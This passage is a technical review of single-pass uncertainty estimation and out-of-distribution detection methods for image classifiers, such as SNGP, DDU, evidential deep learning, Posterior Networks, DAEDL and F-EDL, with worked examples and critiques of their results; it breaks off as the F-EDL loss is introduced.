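*Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2020) argues that a classifier should track an input's distance from the training data. When nothing is known about the labels of OOD inputs, the way to minimize the worst possible loss is to weight the model's prediction by the probability that the input is in-distribution, and an even split among the classes by the remaining probability. For example, if a model with two classes gives "cat" 0.9 and the input has a 60% chance of being in-distribution, the best prediction for "cat" is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.74. The model needs an estimate of that 60%, and the paper proposes to get it from distance.

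They call a model distance aware if some summary of its prediction, such as entropy or variance, satisfies

u(x) = v(d(x, training data))

where v is a monotonic function and d is the average squared distance from x to the training inputs. The choice of an average is odd. If half the training inputs are at −5 and half at 5, then d is 25 at the empty midpoint and 50 at either cluster, so uncertainty that rose with d would be lower where there are no data. The RBF Gaussian process, which they cite as a model that meets the definition, does the sensible thing in this case and is less certain in the gap. The informal idea of distance from the nearest data describes their aim better than the formula.

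The spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process (SNGP) applies spectral normalization to a residual network, which helps the features preserve distances between inputs. It also replaces the final layer with a Gaussian process with an RBF kernel, so that the variance of the logits grows with distance from the training features. To reduce computation, SNGP approximates the kernel with 1,024 random cosine functions and applies a Laplace approximation to their weights. Each prediction needs only one run of the network.

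Liu, Lin and colleagues also tested the two parts separately, with CIFAR-10 as the training data and CIFAR-100 as the OOD data. An ordinary network had an AUPR of 84%. Spectral normalization alone raised it to 86%, the Gaussian process alone to 89%, and the two together to 91%.

The approximation can make SNGP overconfident where it has no data, as van Amersfoort and colleagues showed on a one-dimensional task with a gap in the data. SNGP was very uncertain in the gap when trained on 1,000 points, but as certain there as near the data when trained on a million. A finite set of cosines can represent only a limited range of functions, so enough data in one place determines the predictions everywhere, as in D'Angelo and Henning's example with two hypotheses. Van Amersfoort and colleagues use a different approximation, based on a small set of representative points, which stayed uncertain in the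 gap.

### Separate scores for density and ambiguity

*A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (2022), a longer treatment of SNGP, recommends considering an input's distance from both the training data and the boundary between classes. Combining the two distances in one number can hide the reason for a high uncertainty score. DUQ, for example, gives each class a center in feature space and measures uncertainty by the distance to the nearest center. Mukhoti and colleagues point out that an ambiguous digit falls between two centers, so it looks as uncertain as an input far from all of them.

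Deep Deterministic Uncertainty (DDU) uses separate scores for epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. It trains a residual classifier with spectral normalization, then fits Gaussian discriminant analysis to the classifier's features, with a separate covariance for each class. Low feature density indicates high epistemic uncertainty, and DDU sets a density threshold that about 99% of the training examples exceed. For inputs above the threshold, the entropy of the softmax output measures aleatoric uncertainty. For inputs below it, DDU treats both the entropy and the prediction as unreliable.

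Adding an input to the training set should lower the epistemic uncertainty about it. Feature density tracks this inversely, since adding an example raises the density around it. Softmax entropy does not necessarily fall when an input is added. Mukhoti and colleagues prove that if two inputs have about the same total uncertainty but an ensemble disagrees more on one of them, at least one member has lower entropy on that input.

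They tested DDU on Dirty-MNIST, where softmax entropy had failed to separate ambiguous digits from clothing. To make the ambiguous digits, they blended the internal representations of two real digits in a generative model and decoded the result. Feature density separated the digits from the clothing in a residual network with spectral normalization, but not in two older architectures without residual connections. It did not separate clear digits from ambiguous ones, but DDU uses softmax entropy for that. The test was made easier by discarding blended images on which an ensemble disagreed, which selected ambiguous digits with low epistemic uncertainty.

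A second experiment comes closer to measuring lack of knowledge, because it tests how well each method finds the examples whose labels would teach the network most. Starting from 20 labeled digits, each method repeatedly selected five more to label from a pool of 1,000 clear and 60,000 ambiguous ones. With feature density, the network reached 70% accuracy after 240 labels. With softmax entropy, which favors ambiguous digits, accuracy peaked at about 50%. Mutual information from an ensemble also worked well, so it and feature density seem to pick out similarly useful examples.

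Spectral normalization helped less than the theory might suggest. On a wide residual network trained on CIFAR-10, switching from softmax entropy to feature density raised the AUROC for detecting CIFAR-100 images from 89.4% to 90.9%, and adding spectral normalization raised it to 91.3%. For SVHN, the corresponding figures were 94.4%, 96.1% and 97.9%. Mukhoti and colleagues suggest that residual connections already preserve much of the needed information.

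Feature density also may not measure knowledge directly. A density has to integrate to one, so it depends on the share of training examples near a point, not on their number. If we collected a thousand times as many images of cats and dogs with the same spread of features, q(z) would hardly change, although the network would have far more to learn from. Mukhoti and colleagues did find that density rose as they trained on larger subsets of Dirty-MNIST, while entropy stayed about the same. But they trained a new network on each subset, so the rise may come from changes in the features.

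## How can a network report how much evidence it has?

Knowledge depends on the amount of data, which feature density hardly reflects. Suppose someone repeatedly draws a ball from a bag of red, green and blue balls and puts it back. Before the first draw, a probability of one third for each color is a reasonable estimate. After 147 draws, 49 of each color, one third is still the best estimate, but now good evidence supports it. A softmax output can express the estimate but not the amount of evidence behind it. Several methods therefore train a network to output a distribution over possible class probabilities, which is narrow when there is a lot of evidence and wide when there is little.

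### The Dirichlet distribution

With three classes, every set of probabilities (p₁, p₂, p₃) corresponds to a point in a triangle. The corners stand for certainty about one class, and the center stands for an even split. A softmax classifier outputs one point. A Dirichlet distribution covers the whole triangle, with density

Dir(p; α) = Γ(α₀) / (Γ(α₁) · … · Γ(α_K)) · p₁^(α₁−1) · … · p_K^(α_K−1)

Each class k has one positive parameter αₖ, and the sum of these parameters, α₀, is the precision. The gamma function Γ extends the factorial to all positive numbers, and the fraction makes the density integrate to one. The probability of class k has mean αₖ/α₀ and variance αₖ(α₀ − αₖ)/(α₀²(α₀ + 1)).

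| Parameters | Shape over the triangle | Average probabilities | Standard deviation of p₁ | Mutual information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | Flat | (0.33, 0.33, 0.33) | 0.24 | 0.38 |
| (50, 50, 50) | Narrow peak at the center | (0.33, 0.33, 0.33) | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| (50, 1, 1) | Narrow peak at one corner | (0.96, 0.02, 0.02) | 0.03 | 0.02 |

The last column comes from the earlier decomposition, with draws from the Dirichlet in place of an ensemble's predictions. The first two rows have the same average, but only the first has much epistemic uncertainty. These rows also match the bag of balls, because each observed label adds 1 to the parameter of its class. Observing 49 balls of each color changes (1, 1, 1) to (50, 50, 50).

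Malinin and Gales (2018) point out in *Predictive Uncertainty Estimation via Prior Networks* that an ordinary classifier already nearly fits this scheme. If αₖ = exp(zₖ), the average probabilities equal the softmax output, and the logarithm of the precision is −E, the energy score at T = 1. But adding a constant to every logit changes the precision without changing the average probabilities. The standard loss depends only on those probabilities, so the precision has to be trained separately.

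### Evidence, belief and uncertainty mass

Evidential deep learning (EDL) trains a single network to output the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution. *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty* (Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir, 2018) based it on Dempster–Shafer theory, which assigns belief to sets of possible answers as well as to single answers. Belief assigned to the set of all answers means "I do not know". Audun Jøsang's subjective logic connects such beliefs to Dirichlet distributions. In subjective logic, an opinion consists of a belief bₖ for each class and an uncertainty mass u, all of which sum to one.

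An EDL network computes an opinion as follows:

1. Replace softmax with a function whose outputs are never negative, such as ReLU. The outputs e₁, …, e_K are the evidence for each class.
2. Add 1 to each output to get the Dirichlet parameters, αₖ = eₖ + 1.
3. Add up the parameters to get the precision α₀.
4. Compute the beliefs bₖ = eₖ/α₀ and the uncertainty mass u = K/α₀.
5. Predict the class probabilities αₖ/α₀. These equal bₖ + u/K, so each class receives an equal share of the uncertainty mass.

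| Evidence | Parameters | Precision | Beliefs | Uncertainty mass | Predicted probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | (1, 1, 1) | 3 | (0, 0, 0) | 1 | (0.33, 0.33, 0.33) |
| (1, 0, 0) | (2, 1, 1) | 4 | (0.25, 0, 0) | 0.75 | (0.50, 0.25, 0.25) |
| (27, 0, 0) | (28, 1, 1) | 30 | (0.9, 0, 0) | 0.1 | (0.93, 0.03, 0.03) |
| (9, 9, 9) | (10, 10, 10) | 30 | (0.3, 0.3, 0.3) | 0.1 | (0.33, 0.33, 0.33) |

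Ideally, a digit classifier would produce an output like the first row for a picture of clothing, and one like the last row for a familiar but ambiguous digit.

### The two parts of the loss

Training labels give the right class for an example but not the right amount of evidence. Sensoy and colleagues therefore designed a loss with two parts. The first is the average squared difference between the label and class probabilities drawn from the Dirichlet. With yₖ equal to 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, it works out as

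sum over k of (yₖ − αₖ/α₀)² + αₖ(α₀ − αₖ)/(α₀²(α₀ + 1))

The squared term rewards correct predictions, and the variance term rewards a narrow Dirichlet. If the first class is correct, the loss is 0.83 for evidence (0, 0, 0), 0.50 for (1, 0, 0) and 0.01 for (27, 0, 0). If the second class is correct, the loss for (27, 0, 0) is 1.81, so strong evidence for the wrong class gives a higher loss than no evidence.

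A network can still keep some misleading evidence. Sensoy and colleagues give the example of a digit classifier that treats a large circle as evidence for 0. A 6 may contain the same circle, but if the training set has few such 6s, reducing the evidence from circles could raise the total loss. The second part of the loss penalizes this evidence directly:

λₜ · KL(Dir(α̃), Dir(1, …, 1))

Here α̃ is the list of parameters with the correct class's parameter reset to 1, so the penalty ignores evidence for the correct class. With evidence (27, 2, 0) and the first class correct, α̃ is (1, 3, 1) and the divergence is 0.63. The divergence is zero only when the other classes have no evidence.

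The weight λₜ rises from 0 to 1 over the first ten passes through the training data. A full penalty from the start could push the evidence to zero for examples that the network might later learn to classify. The best weight also seems to vary with the data, since the software library that Hofman and colleagues describe uses a final weight of 1 for CIFAR-10 but 0.01 for ImageNet.

Sensoy and colleagues tested EDL on letters after training on MNIST digits, and on five CIFAR-10 classes after training on the other five. Its predictions for these inputs had higher entropy than those of an ordinary network, an ensemble, Monte Carlo dropout and variational networks. Its accuracy on digits was 99.3%, against 99.4% for the ordinary network. However, they plotted entropy only for the OOD inputs, so the plots don't show how well entropy separates OOD inputs from ID ones. A network that was less certain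 about every input would also have had higher entropy on the OOD inputs.

*Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models* (2025) describes EDL's prior and KL penalty as intended to produce high uncertainty away from the training data. But both parts of the loss use only training examples, so neither directly limits the evidence for an unfamiliar input. Hein and colleagues' argument about ReLU networks also applies here, so the evidence can grow without limit far from the data.

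### Prior Networks learn from OOD examples

Malinin and Gales control the evidence for unfamiliar inputs by training on some. Their Prior Network also outputs Dirichlet parameters, and they want it to produce three shapes: a narrow peak at a corner for a clear input, a narrow peak at the center for an ambiguous one, and a flat distribution for an OOD one. The loss is

average over ID examples of KL(sharp target, output) + average over OOD examples of KL(flat target, output)

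The flat target has every parameter equal to 1. The sharp target is centered near the corner for the correct class, and the developer chooses its precision. The amount of evidence is therefore set by the training targets rather than counted from the data.

Malinin and Gales report that their Prior Network, with CIFAR-10 as the training data, detected SVHN images with an AUROC of 98.5%, compared with 90.1% for an ordinary network's MSP. In a more revealing test, they added so much noise to MNIST digits, in both training and testing, that the classes became hard to tell apart. The entropy of an ordinary network's predictions then detected Omniglot characters with an AUROC of only 58%, down from 99%. The Prior Network's differential entropy, which measures the spread of the Dirichlet itself, still reached 99.8%. But the mutual information computed from the same Dirichlet had an AUROC of 22%,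 far worse than chance. Even with a suitable Dirichlet, detection can depend heavily on which measure is computed from it.

Charpentier, Zügner and Günnemann (2020), in *Posterior Network*, object that no collection of examples can represent everything outside the training distribution, which is also a problem for outlier exposure. They also note that nothing limits the total evidence a Prior Network can assign across all possible inputs. The table shows some of their results for networks trained on MNIST digits, given as AUPR with ID as the positive class and Dirichlet precision as the score.

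| Method | OOD examples in training | Japanese characters | Clothing | Japanese characters, pixel values up to 255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior Network | Random noise | 54% | 72% | 9% |
| Prior Network | Clothing | 78% | 100% | 9% |
| Posterior Network | None | 95% | 97% | 100% |

Training on clothing made clothing easy to detect but helped less with Japanese characters. The last column uses images without the usual rescaling of pixel values to between 0 and 1. Both Prior Networks failed on these images, although they should be the easiest to reject.

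### Posterior Networks turn density into counts

A Posterior Network gets its evidence from the training data's density in feature space. It reduces each input to a few features z and uses a normalizing flow, a reversible network of the same general kind as Glow, to estimate a density for each class. The Dirichlet parameters are

α_c = 1 + N_c · p(z | c)

where N_c is the number of training examples in class c. The second term is a pseudo-count, roughly the number of examples of that class near z. Because the density integrates to one, the pseudo-counts for a class integrate to N_c. Charpentier and colleagues call this total a certainty budget. More evidence in one region of feature space leaves less for the others, so the network can learn where evidence should be low without seeing any OOD examples.

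In the earlier one-feature example, cats have mean 2 and variance 1, and dogs have mean 8 and variance 9. With three examples per class, an input at z = 2 has a pseudo-count of 1.2 for cat and 0.05 for dog, and its uncertainty mass is 0.62. With 3,000 examples per class and the same spread, the pseudo-counts are 1,197 and 54, and the uncertainty mass falls to 0.002. At z = 20, far from both classes, the uncertainty mass is still 0.94 with 3,000 examples per class. Multiplying the density by N_c therefore makes the uncertainty mass depend on the amount of data, which density alone does not reflect.

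These numbers aren't true counts, because density depends on the coordinates. Doubling every feature value in the example would cut the cat pseudo-count at the class mean from 1.2 to 0.6, although the data would be the same. Results also vary with the network that computes the features. For CIFAR-10 against SVHN, Charpentier and colleagues report AUPRs between 58% and 78% across four architectures when they use precision as the score.

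In *Natural Posterior Network*, Charpentier, Borchert and colleagues (2021) replace the separate class densities with one density for all the features, which determines the total evidence. A separate softmax-like output divides that evidence among the classes. The same approach works for predicting quantities and counts. Charpentier and colleagues also prove that, under mild conditions, the evidence approaches zero as one multiplies almost any input by larger and larger numbers, even though the features come from a ReLU network. This avoids the overconfidence that Hein and colleagues proved for ordinary classifiers, but it doesn't prevent feature collapse.

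| Method | Source of evidence | What lowers it for unfamiliar inputs |
|---|---|---|
| EDL | Outputs trained on class labels | No direct constraint |
| Prior Network | Outputs trained to match targets the developer chose | Training on OOD examples |
| Posterior Network | Class size times feature density | A fixed budget for each class |
| Natural Posterior Network | A fixed budget times one feature density | The same budget for all classes together |

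Yoon and Kim's DAEDL later brought feature density into EDL itself.

### Repairs to evidential deep learning

Several other refinements keep the basic design of EDL and change how it assigns or rewards evidence. *Uncertainty Estimation by Fisher Information-based Evidential Deep Learning* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2023) addresses ambiguous images that have only one label. If a 4 looks like a 9, EDL's loss penalizes evidence for 9 even though the image supports it. The paper's method, I-EDL, multiplies each class's part of the squared-error loss by a weight that shrinks as the evidence for that class grows. The weight is 1.64 for a class with no evidence (a Dirichlet parameter of 1) and 0.11, about one sixteenth as much, for a class with nine units of evidence (a parameter of 10). The smaller weight preserves more of the evidence for 9. The weights come from the Fisher information, which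 measures how much information the class probabilities carry about the Dirichlet's parameters. Another term in the loss discourages excessive evidence.

Chen, Gao and Xu (2024) point out in *R-EDL* that adding 1 to the evidence for every class can keep a class's probability low despite strong evidence for it. In a task with 100 classes, 100 units of evidence for one class and none for the others give that class a probability of only 101/200, or about 0.5. R-EDL adds an adjustable number λ instead. With λ = 0.1, the value they used for CIFAR-10, the probability rises to 100.1/110, or 0.91. But in a three-class task with no evidence, parameters of 0.1 no longer give a flat Dirichlet. The average is still an even split, but the density is highest at the corners, so the distribution no longer represents ignorance by treating all sets of class probabilities as equally likely.

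R-EDL also drops the variance term from the loss. The variance keeps falling as evidence for the correct class grows, so minimizing it pushes that evidence up even after the prediction is right. The table compares the methods on CIFAR-10. The AUPR scores use Dirichlet precision as the confidence score and ID data as the positive class.

| Method | Accuracy | AUPR, SVHN | AUPR, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
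| EDL | 83.6% | 79.1% | 84.2% |
| I-EDL | 89.2% | 83.0% | 84.8% |
| R-EDL | 90.1% | 85.0% | 87.7% |

Both refinements also classify much better than EDL, so some of the improvement in detection may come from better classification. On SVHN, the standard deviations over five runs were 3.7 points for EDL, 2.2 for I-EDL and 1.2 for R-EDL, so the smaller differences are uncertain.

*Revisiting Essential and Nonessential Settings of Evidential Deep Learning* (2024) also drops the KL penalty, which was meant to remove misleading evidence. Adding the penalty back to the new method lowered the average AUPR over six OOD datasets by 1.73 points, which suggests that better detection doesn't require it.

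Qu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Hyper-opinion Evidential Deep Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, argue that standard EDL neglects evidence that supports several classes at once. Fur, for example, supports both cat and dog but counts against truck. Their method, hyper-opinion EDL (HEDL), assigns this evidence to the set {cat, dog} and then divides it evenly between the two. With 9 units for cat alone and 18 for {cat, dog}, the precision is 30, the uncertainty mass is 0.1, and the beliefs are 0.6 for cat and 0.3 for dog. If the network ignored the shared evidence, the uncertainty mass would be 0.25, and a familiar animal would look less familiar. In practice, HEDL uses the signs of the final layer's weights to determine which classes each feature supports, instead of listing every possible set.

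Dividing evidence this way is also meant to fix a training problem. When there are many classes, the last-layer weights for some of them receive almost no training signal, and an EDL network may fail to learn those classes. On CIFAR-100, Qu and colleagues measured 71% accuracy for EDL and 77% for an ordinary network. On CIFAR-10, HEDL raised the average AUROC over three OOD datasets from 95.4% to 96.3%, but did slightly worse than EDL on photographs of scenes.

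*Hyper Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Composite Classification Uncertainty* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) applies a related idea to the labels. If a person can't tell whether a blurred image shows a husky or a wolf, the training label can be {husky, wolf}.

### The appeal of a single forward pass

All these methods need only a single forward pass (one run of one network) per prediction, unlike ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout. The Dirichlet's average, mutual information and differential entropy have exact formulas, so computing them requires no sampling. The extra parts can be small. For example, the flows that Charpentier and colleagues used in 2020 added 80 parameters per class to networks with up to 138 million parameters.

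The saving comes with lower accuracy. *Regression Prior Networks* (2020) notes that a Prior Network usually predicts about as well as a single ordinary network, which is typically worse than an ensemble.

An ensemble's uncertainty comes from differences between its networks' predictions, while an evidential network outputs the spread directly, so the spread depends on what the loss rewards. Deng and colleagues cite an argument by Bengs and colleagues that the original EDL loss does not reward a network for reporting its epistemic uncertainty faithfully.

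## What did Yoon and Kim add to evidential networks?

The loss in evidential deep learning (EDL) does not directly limit the evidence for an unfamiliar input. Yoon and Kim showed the consequence on the two-moons data, a toy problem in which two classes form interlocking crescents on a plane. They trained an EDL network and an ordinary softmax classifier and mapped the variance of each network's predictions across the plane. For both networks, the variance was high along the class boundary and low almost everywhere else, even at the OOD points Yoon and Kim had added.

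Yoon and Kim's remedy is density-aware evidential deep learning (DAEDL), which shrinks a network's logits when an input's features are unusual. A year later they published a second method, F-EDL, which doesn't use feature density and replaces the Dirichlet distribution with a more flexible one.

### How DAEDL computes its evidence

DAEDL first changes how the network turns logits into Dirichlet parameters. EDL adds 1 to the evidence for each class. Like R-EDL's designers, Yoon and Kim object that this can keep probabilities too low, and they suspect that this makes class boundaries harder to learn. They drop the 1 and use exponentials of the logits, so the average class probabilities equal the softmax output.

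The full procedure is:

1. Train the network with EDL's loss, using the parameters αₖ = exp(zₖ), where zₖ is the logit for class k. Apply spectral normalization to the layers that compute the features.
2. Fit Gaussian discriminant analysis to the training features, which gives a density q.
3. Compute log q for every training example, and record the lowest value d_min and the highest value d_max.
4. For a new input, compute s = (log q − d_min) / (d_max − d_min). If the result is below 0, use 0, and if it is above 1, use 1.
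5. Multiply every logit by s before taking exponentials, so that αₖ = exp(s · zₖ).

Suppose a three-class network gives an input the logits (4, 1, 0).

| s | Parameters | Precision | Top class probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (54.6, 2.7, 1) | 58.3 | 0.94 |
| 0.25 | (2.7, 1.3, 1) | 5.0 | 0.54 |
| 0 | (1, 1, 1) | 3 | 0.33 |

At s = 0, every parameter is exp(0) = 1, so all classes tie. This gives the flat Dirichlet that EDL uses for an input with no evidence. When s > 0, multiplying the logits by s keeps their order, so the density affects confidence but not the predicted class.

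Yoon and Kim rescale the logarithm of the density to keep the parameters from becoming extreme. The rescaling makes s depend heavily on two training examples, the least typical and the most typical. Suppose nearly all training examples have log densities between 900 and 1,000, but one corrupted image has a log density of 0. An OOD input with a log density of 500 then gets s = 0.5, instead of the s = 0 it would get without the corrupted image.

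Like density itself, s hardly depends on the amount of data, whereas a Posterior Network's pseudo-counts grow with it. Carlotti, Gligić and Farahi (2026) call such uses of density "ad-hoc" in *Density-Informed Pseudo-Counts for Calibrated Evidential Deep Learning*. Their own method calculates the evidence for a class by multiplying the number of training examples, the density at the input and the predicted probability of the class. If the number of examples times the density is 100 and the class probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, the classes get 90 and 10 units of evidence. With ten times as much data and the same density, they would get 900 and 100.

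### Do the theorems support the method?

Yoon and Kim prove four main results about DAEDL. Two restate its formula in other terms. The other two concern distance from the training data and depend on strong assumptions.

One result is that DAEDL gives the same class probabilities as a softmax classifier with temperature 1/s. For example, the logits (4, 1, 0) at s = 0.25 give the same probabilities as ordinary temperature scaling at T = 4. This follows directly from the formula, without any assumptions. Since s is at most 1, the adjustment can only make the class probabilities more even.

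Yoon and Kim also give DAEDL a Bayesian interpretation. The 1 that EDL adds for each class acts as a prior in which every set of class probabilities is equally likely. DAEDL instead sets each class's prior parameter to 0, and its exponentials act as pseudo-counts of observed labels. A Dirichlet whose parameters are all 0 is improper, meaning that it isn't a valid probability distribution, but the posterior is valid because the pseudo-counts are positive. This interpretation is awkward for unfamiliar inputs because at s = 0 each class has a pseudo-count of 1, as if the network had seen one example of every class near the input.

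Yoon and Kim's most relevant result for OOD detection is a proof that as an input moves ever farther from the training data, its Dirichlet parameters all approach 1 and its class probabilities approach an even split. The proof assumes that when the input's average distance from the training inputs grows without limit, the distance between its features and theirs does too. Feature collapse breaks this assumption, and spectral normalization alone doesn't prevent feature collapse.

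Where the assumption holds, s reaches zero at a finite distance, as soon as the density falls below that of the least typical training example. Every input beyond that point gets the same parameters, so DAEDL cannot rank a mildly unusual input against an extremely strange one if both have s = 0. A rare but in-distribution test image can also tie with them.

The remaining result is that DAEDL is distance aware, meaning that its uncertainty rises with an input's average distance from the training features. The proof assumes that s falls as this distance grows, which is most of what needs to be proved. The assumption fails even in the earlier one-feature example, where the training cats are at 1, 2 and 3 and the training dogs are at 5, 8 and 11.

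| Feature of the new input | Average distance from the training features | s |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.3 | 1 |
| 5 | 3.0 | 0.03 |
| 8 | 4.0 | 0.30 |
| 20 | 15 | 0 |
| 200 | 195 | 0 |

An input at 5 is closer to the training features on average than one at 2, but its s is far lower. An input at 8 has an s of only 0.30, even though it is exactly at the average dog. This is a side effect of using one scale for all classes when the dogs' features are more spread out than the cats'.

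Even if s did fall steadily with distance, uncertainty would not necessarily rise. The proof uses the entropy of the class probabilities, which depends on the logits as well as s. An ambiguous digit in the middle of the training data may have equal logits for two classes, and its entropy should then be higher than that of a clear digit slightly farther away.

The experiments use precision rather than entropy as the epistemic score, and precision doesn't always fall as s falls. It is certain to do so only if the logits sum to zero or more. With logits (2, −3, −3), the precision is 7.5 at s = 1 and 2.6 at s = 0.25, but it rises to 3 at s = 0. An input with s = 0 then appears to have slightly more evidence than a more familiar one with s = 0.25. EDL's penalty makes such a rise less likely by pulling the parameters of the wrong classes toward 1, and so their logits toward 0, but doesn't rule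 it out.

Yoon and Kim extend distance awareness from features to inputs by assuming that the network consists of residual blocks. But neither VGG-16, which they use for CIFAR-10, nor their MNIST network has residual connections. Even residual blocks might not be enough, because Yoon and Kim normalize each weight matrix to a spectral norm of 1, which makes the guaranteed lower bound on feature distances zero. The distance results therefore motivate DAEDL, but its value has to be judged from the experiments.

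### Results on digits and photographs

Yoon and Kim trained DAEDL on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and averaged each result over five runs. The table shows the CIFAR-10 results, where precision is the detection score and ID images are the positive class for AUPR.

| Method | Accuracy | AUPR, SVHN | AUPR, CIFAR-100 | AUROC, SVHN | AUROC, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDL | 83.6% | 79.1% | 84.2% | 81.1% | 80.6% |
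| I-EDL | 89.2% | 83.0% | 84.8% | 86.8% | 82.2% |
| DAEDL | 91.1% | 85.5% | 88.2% | 89.2% | 86.0% |

DAEDL did best on every measure. On MNIST, where the older methods already did well, it raised the AUPR from EDL's 96.3% to 99.9% for Japanese characters and from 98.1% to 99.9% for clothing. It also beat EDL on corrupted digits and photographs.

By AUROC, CIFAR-100 is harder for DAEDL to detect than SVHN, and its images resemble the training data more. The AUPR scores are nevertheless higher for CIFAR-100 because the test sets differ in size. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 have 10,000 test images each, while SVHN has 26,032, so a random detector would have an AUPR of 50% against CIFAR-100 and about 28% against SVHN.

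Yoon and Kim took most of the results for older methods from earlier papers instead of retraining those methods. They used the same architectures, but differences in tuning may account for part of the gap between DAEDL and the older methods. They also left out R-EDL, published the same year, though its reported AUPRs are only about half a point below DAEDL's.

The improvement in calibration is larger. Yoon and Kim measured it with the Brier score, the squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the correct label. Lower scores are better, and on their scale DAEDL scored 14.3, EDL 33.4 and I-EDL 35.2. I-EDL is much more accurate than EDL but has a slightly worse Brier score, which fits the complaint that the added 1 keeps probabilities too low even when predictions are right.

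DAEDL's AUPR for separating correct predictions from errors was 99.1%, compared with 97.9% for EDL. This difference is hard to interpret because correct predictions are the positive class, so a random detector's AUPR equals the classifier's accuracy. DAEDL is the more accurate classifier, and its random baseline is therefore 7.6 points higher than EDL's.

### How much does the density contribute?

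Yoon and Kim added the changes to EDL separately and together to find out which ones mattered. They again used precision as the detection score.

| Version | Accuracy | AUPR, SVHN | AUPR, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDL | 83.6% | 79.1% | 84.2% |
| With exponentials | 88.6% | 80.5% | 83.7% |
| With exponentials and density | 88.6% | 85.0% | 87.5% |
| With exponentials and spectral normalization | 91.1% | 84.6% | 87.5% |
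| With all three (DAEDL) | 91.1% | 85.5% | 88.2% |

Most of the gain in accuracy comes from the exponentials, which do little for detection. Adding density leaves accuracy unchanged, as the formula implies. It improves detection by about four points without spectral normalization, but by one point or less with it. On SVHN, the gain with spectral normalization is smaller than DAEDL's standard deviation of 1.4 over the five runs.

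On CIFAR-10, an evidential network with exponentials and spectral normalization detects OOD images almost as well without a density estimate as with one. This is surprising, because the main argument for the method is about density. One possible reason for the result is that limiting how far the layers stretch their inputs also limits the size of the logits, and therefore how much evidence an unusual image can receive.

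Density matters more on MNIST. Adding it to the exponentials raised the AUPR for Japanese characters from 98.9% to 99.8%, whereas adding only spectral normalization left it unchanged.

### Aleatoric and epistemic scores give the same answer

Yoon and Kim tested two detection scores for each evidential network, precision for epistemic uncertainty and the highest average class probability for aleatoric uncertainty. If precision measured lack of knowledge as a separate quantity, one might expect it to detect OOD inputs better. DAEDL's two scores gave almost identical AUPRs, 85.54% and 85.50% on SVHN, and 88.19% and 88.16% on CIFAR-100. EDL's two scores differed by at most 0.3 points on the same tests.

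Part of the explanation is that precision and top probability rank inputs in the same order when an EDL network assigns evidence to only one class. If that class receives e units of evidence and there are K classes, the precision is e + K and the top probability is (e + 1)/(e + K), both of which rise with e. The scores can disagree when several classes have substantial evidence, as should happen with an ambiguous image, but MNIST and CIFAR-10 contain few such images.

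Yoon and Kim's tests therefore show that DAEDL ranks OOD inputs better than EDL does, but they don't show that precision adds information about ignorance that ordinary confidence lacks. Shen et al. (2024) go further in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?* and conclude that when evidential methods do well on practical tasks, they do so "despite their poor uncertainty quantification capabilities".

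Yoon and Kim warn that the network's outputs and its feature density may both fail to capture uncertainty accurately on complex data. They advise practitioners to check whether DAEDL suits their problem before relying on it.

### A distribution with more than one peak

Yoon and Kim (2025) introduced flexible evidential deep learning (F-EDL) in *Uncertainty Estimation by Flexible Evidential Deep Learning*, starting from a problem EDL has with ambiguous images. They trained EDL on Dirty-MNIST, which mixes clear digits with ambiguous ones. The network's epistemic uncertainty for the ambiguous digits overlapped heavily with its uncertainty for pictures of clothing, and was high even for some clear digits. Yoon and Kim suspect that the Dirichlet distribution itself causes this. When all its parameters exceed 1, it has a single peak, so it cannot represent a belief that a digit is either clearly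 a 7 or clearly a 9.

F-EDL uses the flexible Dirichlet, a distribution that the statisticians Andrea Ongaro and Sonia Migliorati described in 2013. It is a weighted mixture of K ordinary Dirichlets:

FD(α, p, τ) = p₁ · Dir(α + τe₁) + … + p_K · Dir(α + τe_K)

Here α + τeₖ is α with τ added to the parameter of class k. To draw from the distribution, one picks a class k with probability pₖ, adds τ to its parameter, and draws a set of class probabilities from the resulting Dirichlet.

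The network computes all three ingredients from the same features:

- The base evidence α has one positive value per class, which the network gets by taking exponentials, as in DAEDL.
- The weights p come from a softmax, so they sum to one.
- The single number τ comes from softplus, the function log(1 + exp(x)), which is always positive.

The average probability of class k is (αₖ + τpₖ)/(α₀ + τ), where α₀ is the sum of the base evidence. This is a weighted average of αₖ/α₀, which has the form of an EDL prediction, and pₖ, which has the form of a softmax prediction. Yoon and Kim describe F-EDL as a mixture of the two kinds of model, but both parts come from one network trained with a single loss, so they may differ from the predictions of a separately trained EDL network and softmax classifier.

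F-EDL measures uncertainty by variance instead of precision. Writing mₖ for the average probability of class k, the measures are

total = 1 − (m₁² + … + m_K²)

epistemic = variance of class 1's probability + … + variance of class K's probability

and aleatoric uncertainty is the difference. The next table compares two distributions with the same average. The ordinary Dirichlet has parameters (5, 5, 1), and the flexible one has α = (1, 1, 1), τ = 8 and p = (0.5, 0.5, 0).

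| Distribution | Average probabilities | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Dirichlet, one peak | (0.45, 0.45, 0.09) | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.05 |
| Flexible Dirichlet, two peaks | (0.45, 0.45, 0.09) | 0.58 | 0.29 | 0.29 |

The flexible version puts half its weight near certainty about the first class and half near certainty about the second. Its variance is therefore much larger, and half of the total uncertainty counts as epistemic.

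Two peaks may not be the right description of an ambiguous digit. If people would label an image 7 half the time and 9 half the time, the true class probabilities are 0.5 and 0.5, and a network that had learned this should have one narrow peak halfway between the classes. Two peaks mean that the label is nearly certain but the network hasn't learned enough to determine which it is. Yoon and Kim want epistemic uncertainty to rise from clear digits to ambiguous digits to clothing. But epistemic uncertainty is usually defined as the uncertainty that more data could remove, so ambiguity that more data would not remove is no reason for it to be higher for ambiguous digits than for clear ones.

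### Training and theory

The loss for F-EDL has two parts:

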